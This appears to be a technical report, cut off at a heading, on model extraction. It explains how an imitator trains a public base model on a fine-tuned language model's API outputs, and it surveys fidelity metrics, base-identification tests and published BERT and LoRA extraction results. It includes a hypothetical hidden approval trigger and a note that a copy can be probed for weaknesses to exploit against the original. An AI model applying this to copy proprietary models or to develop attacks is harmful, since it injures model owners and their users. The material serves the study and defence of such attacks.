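# Reproducing a fine-tuned model's behavior by training its public base model on its outputs

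## Public base models, secret fine-tuning and access to outputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Training one from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Many organizations that want a customized model therefore start with a public base model, a pretrained model whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download. They fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples from their own work. They then keep the new weights secret and give customers access only to the model's answers.

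An outsider can download the public base model behind a fine-tuned model, send prompts to the fine-tuned model, and train the base model on the answers. If this works, the outsider gets a model that behaves much like the fine-tuned one without seeing its secret weights. In this report, the fine-tuned model is the target, the outsider is the imitator, and the model the imitator trains is the copy. Training one model on another's outputs is distillation, whether or not the owner permits it. When the owner has not agreed, security researchers call it model extraction or model stealing, and they often call the target a victim and the copy a substitute or surrogate.

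In an invented running example, an insurer downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on several thousand past claims, each paired with the letter a senior adjuster wrote. The resulting assistant reads a claim, works out what the policy covers and drafts a reply in the house style. It treats a slow leak as wear and a burst pipe as covered damage, sends every water claim above $5,000 to a human adjuster, and declines to give legal advice. Brokers pay to use it through a web service, but one of them wants to own a copy instead.

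### Adapters, and where they run

The insurer need not store a second full set of 8 billion weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices (times a constant, omitted here):

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } d \times r, \quad A \text{ is } r \times k.$$

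The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. The LoRA adapter is the set of these small factors for all the matrices that have them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customized version from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions on one shared base would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full models. Suppose the insurer's model has 32 layers, with a rank-8 adapter on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each. The secret part is then about 4.2 million numbers, or about 8 MB at two bytes each, while the public weights take up 16 GB.

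In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and Fang (2025) subtracted the base weights from fully fine-tuned models of the Amazon Nova family, replaced the difference with a low-rank approximation, and found a negligible loss of performance. An imitator without the fine-tuned weights can't use this method, but the result suggests that the change made by fine-tuning is often compact, even when every weight is updated.

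Customers usually reach a customized model through an API, which accepts text and returns text, while the base and adapter stay on a server. Since adapters are small, an operator can keep one base in memory and serve many adapters with it. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, describe three systems that do this efficiently (S-LoRA, Punica and dLoRA) and note that none of them by itself hides an adapter from whoever runs the machines. Their own design hides the adapter by using a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. The base does not need to be secret, but the adapter arrives encrypted, and its owner releases the key only after checking what software the region is running. In 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as plain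 inference in the same region and took about 1% longer. The design is not meant to prevent someone from copying the model through its legitimate outputs.

The other common arrangement puts the model on the customer's own device. A customer can read a device's ordinary memory, so the owner leaves the public base on the device's graphics processor and keeps the adapter in secure hardware or on a remote server. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses secure hardware for the adapter alone, because running a whole network there can be up to 50 times slower. The design was tested mainly on image classifiers, against simulated attackers limited to 30,000 queries. Their copies of the split model matched their copies of a model kept entirely inside the secure hardware (p = 0.81 for a difference). Some copies started from the target's own public backbone and others from a different network.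 The split thus gave attackers no detectable advantage beyond the model's answers. An imitator needs only those answers, though, and *TEESlice* is not designed to stop leakage through them.

Some owners may also hide the base model. *LoREnc* (2026) describes a scheme for devices that encrypts both the base weights and the adapters. This keeps the base secret only if it isn't public, since an imitator could otherwise download it.

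### The target and the copy as changes to one base

The public base model has weights $\theta_0$, and the target has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the secret fine-tuning delta. The imitator downloads $\theta_0$ and trains a change $\varphi$, starting from $\varphi = 0$, to get a copy with weights $\theta_0 + \varphi$. With LoRA, $\varphi$ starts at zero automatically because the matrix $B$ is initialized to zeros. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) points out that the adapter therefore accumulates only what it learns from the other model's outputs.

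*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem in nearly these terms for image classifiers. It distinguishes identical-backbone attacks, where the copy starts from the target's own base, from cross-backbone attacks, where it starts from a different one. For language models, these can be called same-base and cross-base attacks. A cross-base copy has weights $\theta_0' + \varphi$, where $\varphi$ has to compensate for the difference between the two bases as well as reproduce the fine-tuning.

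*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides model extraction into three steps, which are generating queries, collecting responses and training. Testing the result adds a fourth.

1. The imitator chooses prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The broker could take old claims from its own files, or have some other model invent claims. The number of distinct prompts available is the data budget.
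2. The imitator sends the prompts to the target and stores the answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The number of calls that the imitator can make is the query budget. It can exceed the data budget, since nothing prevents the broker from asking the same question five times.
3. The imitator trains $\theta_0 + \varphi$ on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, adjusting $\varphi$ so that the copy gives the target's answers a higher probability.
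4. The imitator tests the copy on claims that played no part in the training and compares its answers with the target's (their rate of agreement, or fidelity, is one of several measures). The untouched base belongs in the comparison too, because an 8-billion-parameter model can draft a passable letter before anyone trains it on claims.

### What the training minimizes

The usual loss in the third step is the negative log-probability of the target's answers under the copy:

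$$L(\varphi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_0+\varphi}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An answer is a sequence of tokens, so each term is a sum, over positions, of the log-probability that the copy gives to the answer's next token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The objective is the same one that Hu and colleagues give for ordinary fine-tuning, except that here the target wrote the answers.

To see what a low loss means, fix one prompt $x$. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target gives answer $y$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the copy does. The expected loss on that prompt, over the answers that the target might give, is

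$$-\sum_y q \log p \;=\; -\sum_y q \log q \;+\; \sum_y q \log \frac{q}{p} \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The middle expression comes from adding and subtracting $\log q$. The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the target's answers, which measures how much they vary and does not depend on $\varphi$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from target to copy, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means bringing the copy's distribution of answers as close as possible to the target's, as measured by KL divergence.

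For example, suppose the assistant must answer one claim with "approve" or "refer", and the target picks "approve" 90% of the time while the base model picks each half the time. The entropy is about 0.33 (with natural logarithms) and the KL divergence from target to base is about 0.37, so training begins with an expected loss of 0.69 and can reduce it to 0.33 at best. A copy that picked "approve" 99% of the time would have a loss of 0.47, higher than that of a copy that matched the target's 90%.

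At the start of training, when $\varphi = 0$, the KL term measures how far fine-tuning moved the model on that prompt. If the insurer's fine-tuning did not change how the assistant answers cooking questions, then training the base model on those answers will, on average, not move it in any direction, however many cooking questions the broker asks.

The identity concerns an average over all the answers the target might give, but the imitator often sees only one per prompt, so a real training run fits a noisy sample of $q$. Also, $q$ is the distribution as the service delivers it, so if the API always returns the most probable token or puts a hidden instruction in front of every prompt, the copy will fit the resulting behavior.

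### Same answers, different weights

Setting $\varphi = \Delta$ would bring the KL term to zero. So would many other choices. Take the two factors of a LoRA adapter and any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$, and replace $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$. Then

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA,$$

and the model computes exactly the same function as before. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, had to build this symmetry into networks that take adapters as their input, because two adapters can look unrelated as lists of numbers and still be functionally identical. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) treats it as a gauge symmetry, the physicists' term for a change of description that alters nothing real. At rank 8, $R$ has 64 free entries for each adapted matrix. Even an imitator who matched the insurer's change to the weights perfectly would almost certainly hold a different $B$ and a different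 $A$.

That symmetry leaves the product $BA$, and therefore $\Delta$, unchanged. But different products can also give the same answers on the broker's prompts. Suppose that, over all those prompts, the inputs to some layer lie in a smaller subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space, and let $D$ be a nonzero matrix that sends every vector in that subspace to zero. Then $\Delta$ and $\Delta + D$ give the same answers to every one of those prompts, and so have the same loss. They may disagree on a new kind of prompt whose inputs fall outside the subspace, so agreement on water claims is weak evidence of agreement on, say, marine cargo.

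Recovering a model's weights is a different task from reproducing its behavior and usually much harder, although it can be easy for simple models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked logistic regressions, which turn $d$ input numbers into a probability $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. The log-odds of that probability are $w \cdot x + \beta$, which gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are enough to solve for them. They trained a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's prediction service, then needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to produce a duplicate that agreed with it on every input they tested. Neither the target nor the duplicate had a base model. No comparable attack exists for a whole language model, and Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery of the weights impractical at billions of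 parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also treat the recovery of training data as a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker looks for prompts that make a model reproduce passages it has memorized. In the insurer's case, those passages would be customers' names and claim files, and exposing them would be a serious breach even if nobody copied the assistant's judgment. The broker wants the judgment and doesn't need the files, but any customer details that the assistant repeats in its answers would still end up in the copy's training set.

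### Finding out which base the target uses

To train a copy from the same base, an imitator must know which base the target uses, and the owner often discloses it. Some open licenses require a product to credit the model it builds on, and a model card, the description published with a model, commonly names the parent. If the owner doesn't disclose the base, the imitator can try to infer it from the target's behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends a suspect model short random prompts with no obvious continuation and records the first token of each reply. The test then checks whether these tokens match the candidate parent's significantly more often than they match those of unrelated control models. This works because fine-tuning usually changes a model's output distribution only slightly. On more than 600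 models from the sharing platform Hugging Face, 90–95% of the parent-child pairs that the test flagged were real, and it found 80–90% of all real pairs.

Those models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so the insurer's model is larger than any tested, and heavy fine-tuning can weaken the signal. The test was meant for developers who suspect that someone has broken a license, but an imitator can use it equally well. An imitator could also use *Stemma* (2026), a later test that needs detailed access to the candidate parent but only text from the suspect. Someone who has downloaded a public base and has an API account has both. Both tests assume that the suspect model's owner has not tried to disguise its outputs. A broker who guesses the wrong base still gets a copy, but one built on a different base from the insurer's.

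### Where the method comes from

Distillation began as a way for owners to shrink their own models. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists several earlier names for the idea, including "model compression", which dates back to 2006 work by Cristian Bucilă and colleagues. The current name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). They argued that a network's knowledge is better thought of as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can take over, than as the values of its parameters.

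Their best-known demonstration used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way without regularization, made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. There was no common base here, and the two networks did not even have the same size. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. After they corrected a single bias term, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, a digit it had never seen. The large network's probabilities for other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. (An API that returns only text gives away much less.)

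In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used outputs to copy models from commercial prediction services, where the copier is a paying customer and the owner would object. They built on work by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who had shown how to learn a simple classifier from its yes-or-no answers alone. Most services at the time also returned confidence values, which made the equation-solving attack possible. Withholding these values raised the number of queries needed by up to a factor of 100 but did not stop the copying.

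Attacks on language models followed, first on classifiers built from BERT, an early public base model from Google. Studies that focus on the secret adapter on a known public base came much later. Wang and colleagues presented theirs in 2025 as a new direction for the field, and they targeted image classifiers. For language models, much of the evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions, and in many of them the target and the copy started from different bases.

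## What counts as a successful copy

Researchers also judge copies by four different standards. Task accuracy measures how often the copy's answers are right, and fidelity measures how often they match the target model's. Functional equivalence requires a match on every possible input, and indistinguishability requires that a tester with limited means can't tell the two models apart. A copy can do well on one standard and badly on another. Suppose the broker's copy gets 64 of 100 test claims right and the insurer's assistant gets 70. The copy might give the assistant's answer on 94 of those claims or on only 34, and an adjuster who reads both sets of letters might or might not be able to tell which model wrote which.

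### Right answers and the target's answers

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out the difference between accuracy and fidelity for classifiers. Write $T(x)$ for the target's answer to input $x$, $C(x)$ for the copy's, and $y$ for the correct one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[C(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[C(x) = T(x)].$$

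A copy's fidelity (how often it matches the target) and its accuracy (how often it is correct) both depend on which inputs the tester uses, such as the claims a broker handles in a year. The two measures are the same if the target never errs, but they conflict when it does. If an insurer's assistant wrongly treats a cracked shower tray as wear, repeating the mistake raises a copy's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

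Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as little as 80% of items. On 100 claims, each gets 10 wrong. If they err on different claims, they disagree on 20 and agree on 80. If they make the same 10 mistakes in the same way, they agree on all 100. In general, for two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$,

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

The lower limit holds because the models must both be right on at least $a + b - 1$ of the items. The upper limit holds because the models must disagree on at least a share of items equal to the gap between their scores. For scores of 70% and 64%, the limits are 34% and 94%.

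The two measures can also rank copying methods differently. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 1,000 queries, a cross-base setting. One method, Model Leeching, keeps only the answer it can parse out of each reply. Its copy solved tasks about as well as any of the others, averaging 61.05% on six benchmarks against a best of 61.12%. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity on separate open-ended prompts with BERTScore, which uses another model's representations to compare two texts. On this measure, Model Leeching's copy wrote least like the target, scoring 0.073 against 0.349 for the best method.

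### Fidelity when the output is text

Two letters about the same claim will almost never match word for word. Zhao and colleagues call exact matching impractical for this kind of output and describe looser measures, such as how often two models give equivalent answers, or how low a probability each model assigns to the other's text. The broker could reduce every letter to its decision (pay, refuse or refer) and compare the decisions.

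Random sampling can give a perfect copy a lower fidelity score than an imperfect one. If the assistant approves a particular claim 90% of the time and refers it 10% of the time, two runs of the assistant agree on that claim only 82% of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A perfect copy would therefore have a fidelity of 82% on that claim, while a copy that always approved it would have 90%. To interpret a fidelity score, a tester has to ask the target the same questions twice and measure how often its answers match.

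Classifiers that return one fixed label avoid this problem, but copies of them still fall short of full agreement. Jagielski and colleagues trained small image classifiers on a target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The copies used the target's own training images and settings, and every network started from random weights instead of a pretrained base. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Agreement was 93.7% when they also reused the target's initial weights and the order of its training examples, which left the graphics processor's arithmetic as the only source of randomness. Two models that are each 90% accurate, the base accuracy on this test, must agree on at least 80% of images. Agreement was well above that minimum, so the models must have shared many of their mistakes.

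Two high-fidelity copies can also treat the same person differently. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied small networks that predict facts about people from survey records, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. The networks had a single hidden layer and no pretrained base. The researchers then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. On the income task, with at most 3% of units off, the variants stayed close to the target overall. But the variant that differed most from the original copy disagreed with it on 8–10% of people, and 20–74% of people got a different prediction from at least one variant. The second range depends heavily on the number of variants, so the 8–10% figure better indicates how much two faithful copies can differ. The gaps between predictions for Black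 and white people also varied across the variants.

### Agreement on every input

A copy is functionally equivalent to the fine-tuned model if its output $C(x)$ equals the fine-tuned model's output $T(x)$ for every input $x$, including inputs that nobody would normally send. The two models' weights can differ. For language models that sample their answers, the natural version of this definition is that both models give every possible answer the same probability on every prompt.

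Jagielski and colleagues proved that this standard can be infeasible to meet even for a small network. They constructed networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, and finding that fraction takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width. The insurer could build something similar by training its assistant to approve any claim that contains a certain 12-character code. A broker who never types the code will not learn that it exists. Access to the weights doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

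Some very small networks are easier to copy. Jagielski and colleagues solved for the weights of two-layer digit classifiers directly, without a base model. For networks of up to 50,000 parameters, the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. For a network of 100,000 parameters, the copy took more than a million queries and disagreed with the target on two images. The method needs the network's raw output scores at 64-bit precision, and the researchers could not extend it to deeper networks. The broker's target has 8 billion parameters and returns letters instead of raw scores.

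### The untouched base as a baseline

A same-base copy can score well before it has learned anything from the target. Suppose that on a set of 100 difficult claims the base gets 40 right, the target 70 and the copy 64. The copy reaches 91% of the target's score, which sounds like nearly complete success. But the untouched base alone already reaches 57%. The share of the gap closed removes what the base could do anyway:

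$$\frac{\text{copy} - \text{base}}{\text{target} - \text{base}} = \frac{64 - 40}{70 - 40} = \frac{24}{30} = 80\%.$$

A copy that had learned nothing would get 57% by the simple ratio and 0% by this one.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the same calculation for another purpose and called it "performance gap recovered". They trained large models on the answers of smaller ones. The gap was the difference between the small model's score and the large model's score after training on correct answers.

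The ratio becomes unreliable when the gap is small. With 200 test claims, chance alone gives the copy's score a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If fine-tuning added 30 points, the share of the gap closed is uncertain by about 11 percentage points. If it added 2 points, the uncertainty is 170 percentage points and the ratio is useless. The gap can also be negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which adopts the measure from Burns and colleagues, reports that the supposedly weaker Mistral-7B scored 89.4% on a common-sense test, while Llama3-8B trained on correct answers scored 89.1%. The paper treats the ratio as invalid in such cases. The broker could have a similar problem with cooking questions if training on claims had made the insurer's assistant slightly worse at them.

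Fidelity needs a baseline for the same reason. Jagielski and colleagues took a target model trained on a billion private Instagram images and used its outputs on public ImageNet pictures to train a different network that shared no base with it. The copy's fidelity was 96.2% by a lenient measure that counts a model's five best guesses. But the same network had a fidelity of 95.1% when trained on ImageNet's own labels instead of the target's outputs. Nearly all of the agreement came from both models being good at recognizing objects. If the insurer's base model already agrees with the assistant on 75% of claims, a copy with 90% fidelity has removed 15 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement, or 60%.

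Published work often leaves out the information needed for this correction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, found that papers often omit whether the copy started from a pretrained model. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues has no row for the untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the copies' average of 61% doesn't show how much they learned from the target. For a fair baseline, a tester should give the raw pretrained model the same instructions as the copy, and perhaps a few example letters. Without them, the model may be able to judge a claim but still fail because it doesn't reply in the expected format, and some of the gap between it and the copy would reflect only that difference.

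### A guessing game

An average can miss differences that are easy to notice. A copy may make the right decision in every letter and still be recognizable because it uses bullet points where the assistant writes paragraphs. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) borrows a test for such differences from cryptography. The test is a game between a tester and a challenger who holds both models.

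1. The challenger flips a coin in secret and connects the tester to either the target or the copy.
2. The tester sends up to $q$ prompts and reads the answers. Each prompt may depend on earlier answers.
3. The tester guesses which model wrote them.

The tester's advantage is the distance between the probability of a correct guess and one half. It is 0 for a tester who guesses at random and 0.5 for one who is always right. Hasan calls a copy $(\epsilon, q, t, \mathbb{A})$-behaviorally indistinguishable from its target if no tester in the class $\mathbb{A}$, limited to $q$ prompts and an amount of computation $t$, has an advantage greater than $\epsilon$ on a stated distribution of prompts. An experiment can include only a few testers from the class, so it can show that a copy fails this standard but can't prove that it passes.

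Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summaries, formatting, contradictory instructions and sensitive topics. Hasan trained each copy's LoRA adapters on the target's answers to 4,000 of these prompts and tested the copy on the other 1,000. One copy started from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and its target was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The other started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its target was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each copy belongs to the same model family as its target, but the two differ in size and do not share a base, so both are cross-base tests.

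| Test | Qwen, untouched | Qwen, copy | Llama, untouched | Llama, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target's answers | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy of DistilBERT as tester | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa as tester | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy of a language model as judge | 65.8% | 58.1% | – | – |

Similarity here is the average cosine between numerical representations of the two models' answers, where 1 means they point in the same direction. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small language models that Hasan trained to recognize which model had written an answer. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the Llama copy, but DistilBERT had an advantage of 0.045, so using only RoBERTa would have made the copy seem indistinguishable from the original.

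The judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, received a prompt with one answer from each Qwen model and had to identify the target's. Its advantage fell from 0.158 with the untouched model to 0.081 with the copy. Hasan showed it each pair in both orders and counted only the cases where it chose the same answer twice, which were 64% of the pairs with the untouched model and 53% with the copy. A judge choosing at random would be consistent on half the pairs, so this judge often could not tell the answers apart, and a more capable one might have done better.

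A small advantage in telling two models apart also adds up over many answers, so the broker's copy could pass for the assistant in one letter but not over a month of correspondence. DistilBERT identified which model in the Qwen pair wrote a single answer 59.8% of the time. If its mistakes on different prompts were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote of its guesses on 101 answers from one model would be right about 98% of the time.

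The judge was best at telling the Qwen copy from the original on formatting, prompts with typos or reworded instructions, specialist technical questions and coding. It was close to chance on sensitive topics, ambiguous requests, general questions and summaries. But one of Hasan's trained classifiers did best on sensitive topics, at 58.3% accuracy, so the judge and the classifier disagreed about where the copy was weakest. Each category had only 60 to 120 test prompts. Hasan also read the answers and found that cautions on sensitive topics, requests for clarification and the handling of conflicting instructions had transferred less reliably than general meaning and format. Concentrating the queries on prompts where the two models disagreed most did not consistently help.

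All the prompts came from templates, so the test prompts probably resembled the training prompts more than real customers' questions would. People can also do the testing, but they may miss a wrong decision if the letter is fluent.

### Which standard matters to whom

A competitor who wants to sell a claims service needs accuracy, and a copy that corrected the insurer's mistakes would be a better product. For the competitor, the share of the gap closed measures how much the queries added to a base model that anyone can download for free. A broker who wants to predict whether this particular insurer will pay should prefer fidelity, even if the copy is less accurate, because the broker needs to predict wrongful refusals too.

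A customer who switches from the assistant to a cheaper copy cares about how the copy handles particular claims, and an overall score can hide the loss of a whole rule. Suppose the assistant sends water claims above $5,000 to a human adjuster, and these claims make up 3% of the test set. A copy that never sends them loses at most three points of fidelity, and the customer may not find out until the copy mishandles a large claim. The customer therefore needs accuracy and fidelity for each type of claim, with separate tests of the rules that matter most. Indistinguishability matters mainly if the customer's software or staff depend on the exact form of the letters.

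Someone who wants to study the target through a copy needs the copy to reproduce the target's mistakes as well, often on strange inputs. Jagielski and colleagues describe attackers who copy a model to find its weaknesses and then exploit them in the original. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, the copy agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary pictures, but on only 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random-pixel images. Functional equivalence would remove this problem, but no feasible amount of testing could establish it for a language model. A researcher who wants to know whether claimants can get legal advice out of the assistant by posing as lawyers should therefore measure the copy's fidelity on prompts of that kind, and try whatever works on the copy against the assistant itself.

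## How much it helps to start from the same base model

The broker can start from any model that is free to download. One candidate is the insurer's own base, but others may be larger, newer or better at writing letters. The case for the insurer's base is a short argument:

1. Fine-tuning changes a model only a little.
2. The public base therefore already holds most of what the target knows.
3. An imitator who starts from that base has only a small change to learn, and a modest number of answers should be enough to learn it.

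### Where the small-change argument can fail

The small size of LoRA adapters supports the claim that fine-tuning changes little. The insurer's adapter is about 8 MB, compared with 16 GB of public weights. But a small change in the weights can change behavior a lot. For example, moving one threshold could turn thousands of approvals into referrals. Some owners also train for much longer than others, and an insurer that trained on forty years of Hungarian claim files could end up with a model very different from the public base.

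The base model may also lack facts that the target learned in fine-tuning. Suppose the insurer has trained its assistant on the $5,000 limit for water claims and a list showing which of 1,000 local repair firms it approves. The base can already handle sums of money and referrals, so the broker needs only one number to reproduce the limit. If that number could be any whole dollar amount up to $100,000, the broker could find it with 17 well-chosen claims, because each answer halves the remaining range. But no public model contains the list, and if one firm's status doesn't help predict another's, the broker needs about 1,000 answers to recover it, even though the limit and the list would both fit easily in the same small adapter.

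The conclusion also depends on the prompts, since cooking questions would reveal neither the limit nor the list.

Even when the premises hold, they support starting from a good base more strongly than starting from the target's own. Another company's model has also read about burst pipes. In the notation used earlier, a same-base copy begins training with a divergence of $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_0})$ from the target, and a cross-base copy begins with $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\theta_0'})$. The second is usually larger, but it could be smaller if the other base happens to write more like the insurer's assistant. (Shared starting weights may also help for a separate reason, because a gradient step toward the target's outputs can then pull the copy's weights toward the target's.)

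The argument for starting from the same base model is strongest when the owner leaves the base unchanged and adds only a final classification layer. The imitator can then run the public base to compute its output vector $h(x)$ for any text $x$. The classification scores are $Wh(x) + b$, so only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are unknown. If the API returns exact probabilities, the imitator can solve for $W$ and $b$ using the log-odds, which are linear in $h(x)$, much as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. With a 768-dimensional $h(x)$, 769 suitable queries would be enough. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Beguelin, Tople and colleagues obtained high-fidelity copies in this setting from a small number of ordinary-looking queries. When the owner had also fine-tuned the base, they had to combine algebra with training on the target's outputs.

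### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested the usual case, in which fine-tuning changes the whole network. In their main experiments, the target and the copy both started from BERT-large, a 24-layer public model from Google, with a small, randomly initialized output layer added to each. The imitator had none of the target's training data.

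The targets performed four tasks. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

Krishna and colleagues built some queries by stringing together random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary and others from real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For tasks that need two inputs, they made the second from the first. For MNLI, they replaced three words of the first sentence with random ones. For SQuAD, they drew random words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark, so even the real Wikipedia paragraphs came with meaningless questions.

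| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Agreement with target, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 84.7% |

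All the scores come from real test questions. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Except in the last row, the number of queries equals the size of the target's training set. The costs are estimates based on Google Cloud's prices for comparable services.

The BoolQ copy's accuracy makes it look better than it is, because always giving the more common answer already scores 62.1%. With 9,427 queries, the copy closed only about a third of the gap between that baseline and the target's score. With 50 times as many queries, it closed about three quarters.

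The other tasks needed fewer queries relative to the size of their training sets, but the difference varied widely. With Wikipedia text and a tenth of the standard number of queries, the SST2 copy still scored 89.6%, but the SQuAD copy fell to 72.4. With ten times the standard number, the SQuAD copy reached 89.4, and even the copy trained on random words reached 85.8. Returning only the target's chosen label, without its probabilities, lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three classification tasks.

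People could make little sense of these queries. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random seeds, then picked nonsense questions that all five answered identically. Human annotators matched the models' answers 23% of the time for Wikipedia paragraphs and 22% for random words, compared with 77% for real SQuAD questions. The annotators said they looked for words shared by the question and the paragraph. This seems to explain some of the signal in the data, but most of it remains unexplained.

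Agreement among the five targets, which were trained on the same real data with different seeds, gives a baseline for judging the copy. On real test questions, the targets' answers agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the Wikipedia-trained copy agreed with its target at 86.6. On fresh nonsense of the Wikipedia kind, the targets agreed with one another at only 53.0, but the copy agreed with its target at 59.2. For random words, the figures were 41.2 and 50.5. The copy had apparently learned some of its target's reactions to nonsense that the other targets did not share, though it was still far from functionally equivalent to its target.

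### Different and untrained starting models

Krishna and colleagues also varied the starting models, using BERT-large and the 12-layer BERT-base. With Wikipedia queries, the copies got these scores on MNLI and SQuAD:

| | Target from BERT-large | Target from BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from BERT-large | 77.8% / 86.1 | 76.3% / 84.2 |
| Copy from BERT-base | 72.5% / 81.2 | 75.7% / 83.0 |

Each base model is used for both targets and copies, so differences in the models' strength cancel out. Same-base pairs average 76.75% on MNLI and cross-base pairs average 74.4%, so sharing a base adds 2.35 points. On SQuAD it adds 1.85 points. These gains are modest, and an imitator who can choose the starting model may do better with a different base. When the target came from BERT-base, a copy from BERT-large beat the same-base copy on both tasks.

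A stronger base model from another family had a similar advantage. XLNet-large, a public model with a different design, scores 92.8 on SQuAD after training on the real data, 2.2 points above BERT-large. When both were trained on a BERT-large target's outputs, the XLNet copy scored 3.1 points higher than the BERT copy with Wikipedia queries and 1.8 points higher with random words. These leads are about as large as the 2.2-point gap on the real data, even though only the BERT copy shared a base model with the target.

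Removing pretraining lowered the score far more. QANet, a reading-comprehension network with 1.3 million parameters, started from random weights apart from its ready-made word vectors. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, which shows that it could learn the task. With the Wikipedia queries it scored 58.9, a loss of about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT-large. Without the word vectors it scored 54.0. QANet is also much smaller than BERT, which may explain part of the difference.

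Krishna and colleagues conclude that imitators should start from the most powerful model they can get, and that matching the target's architecture is "a secondary concern". Their results are strong evidence that starting from a pretrained model makes copying easier, but weak evidence that this model should be the target's own base.

### StolenLoRA

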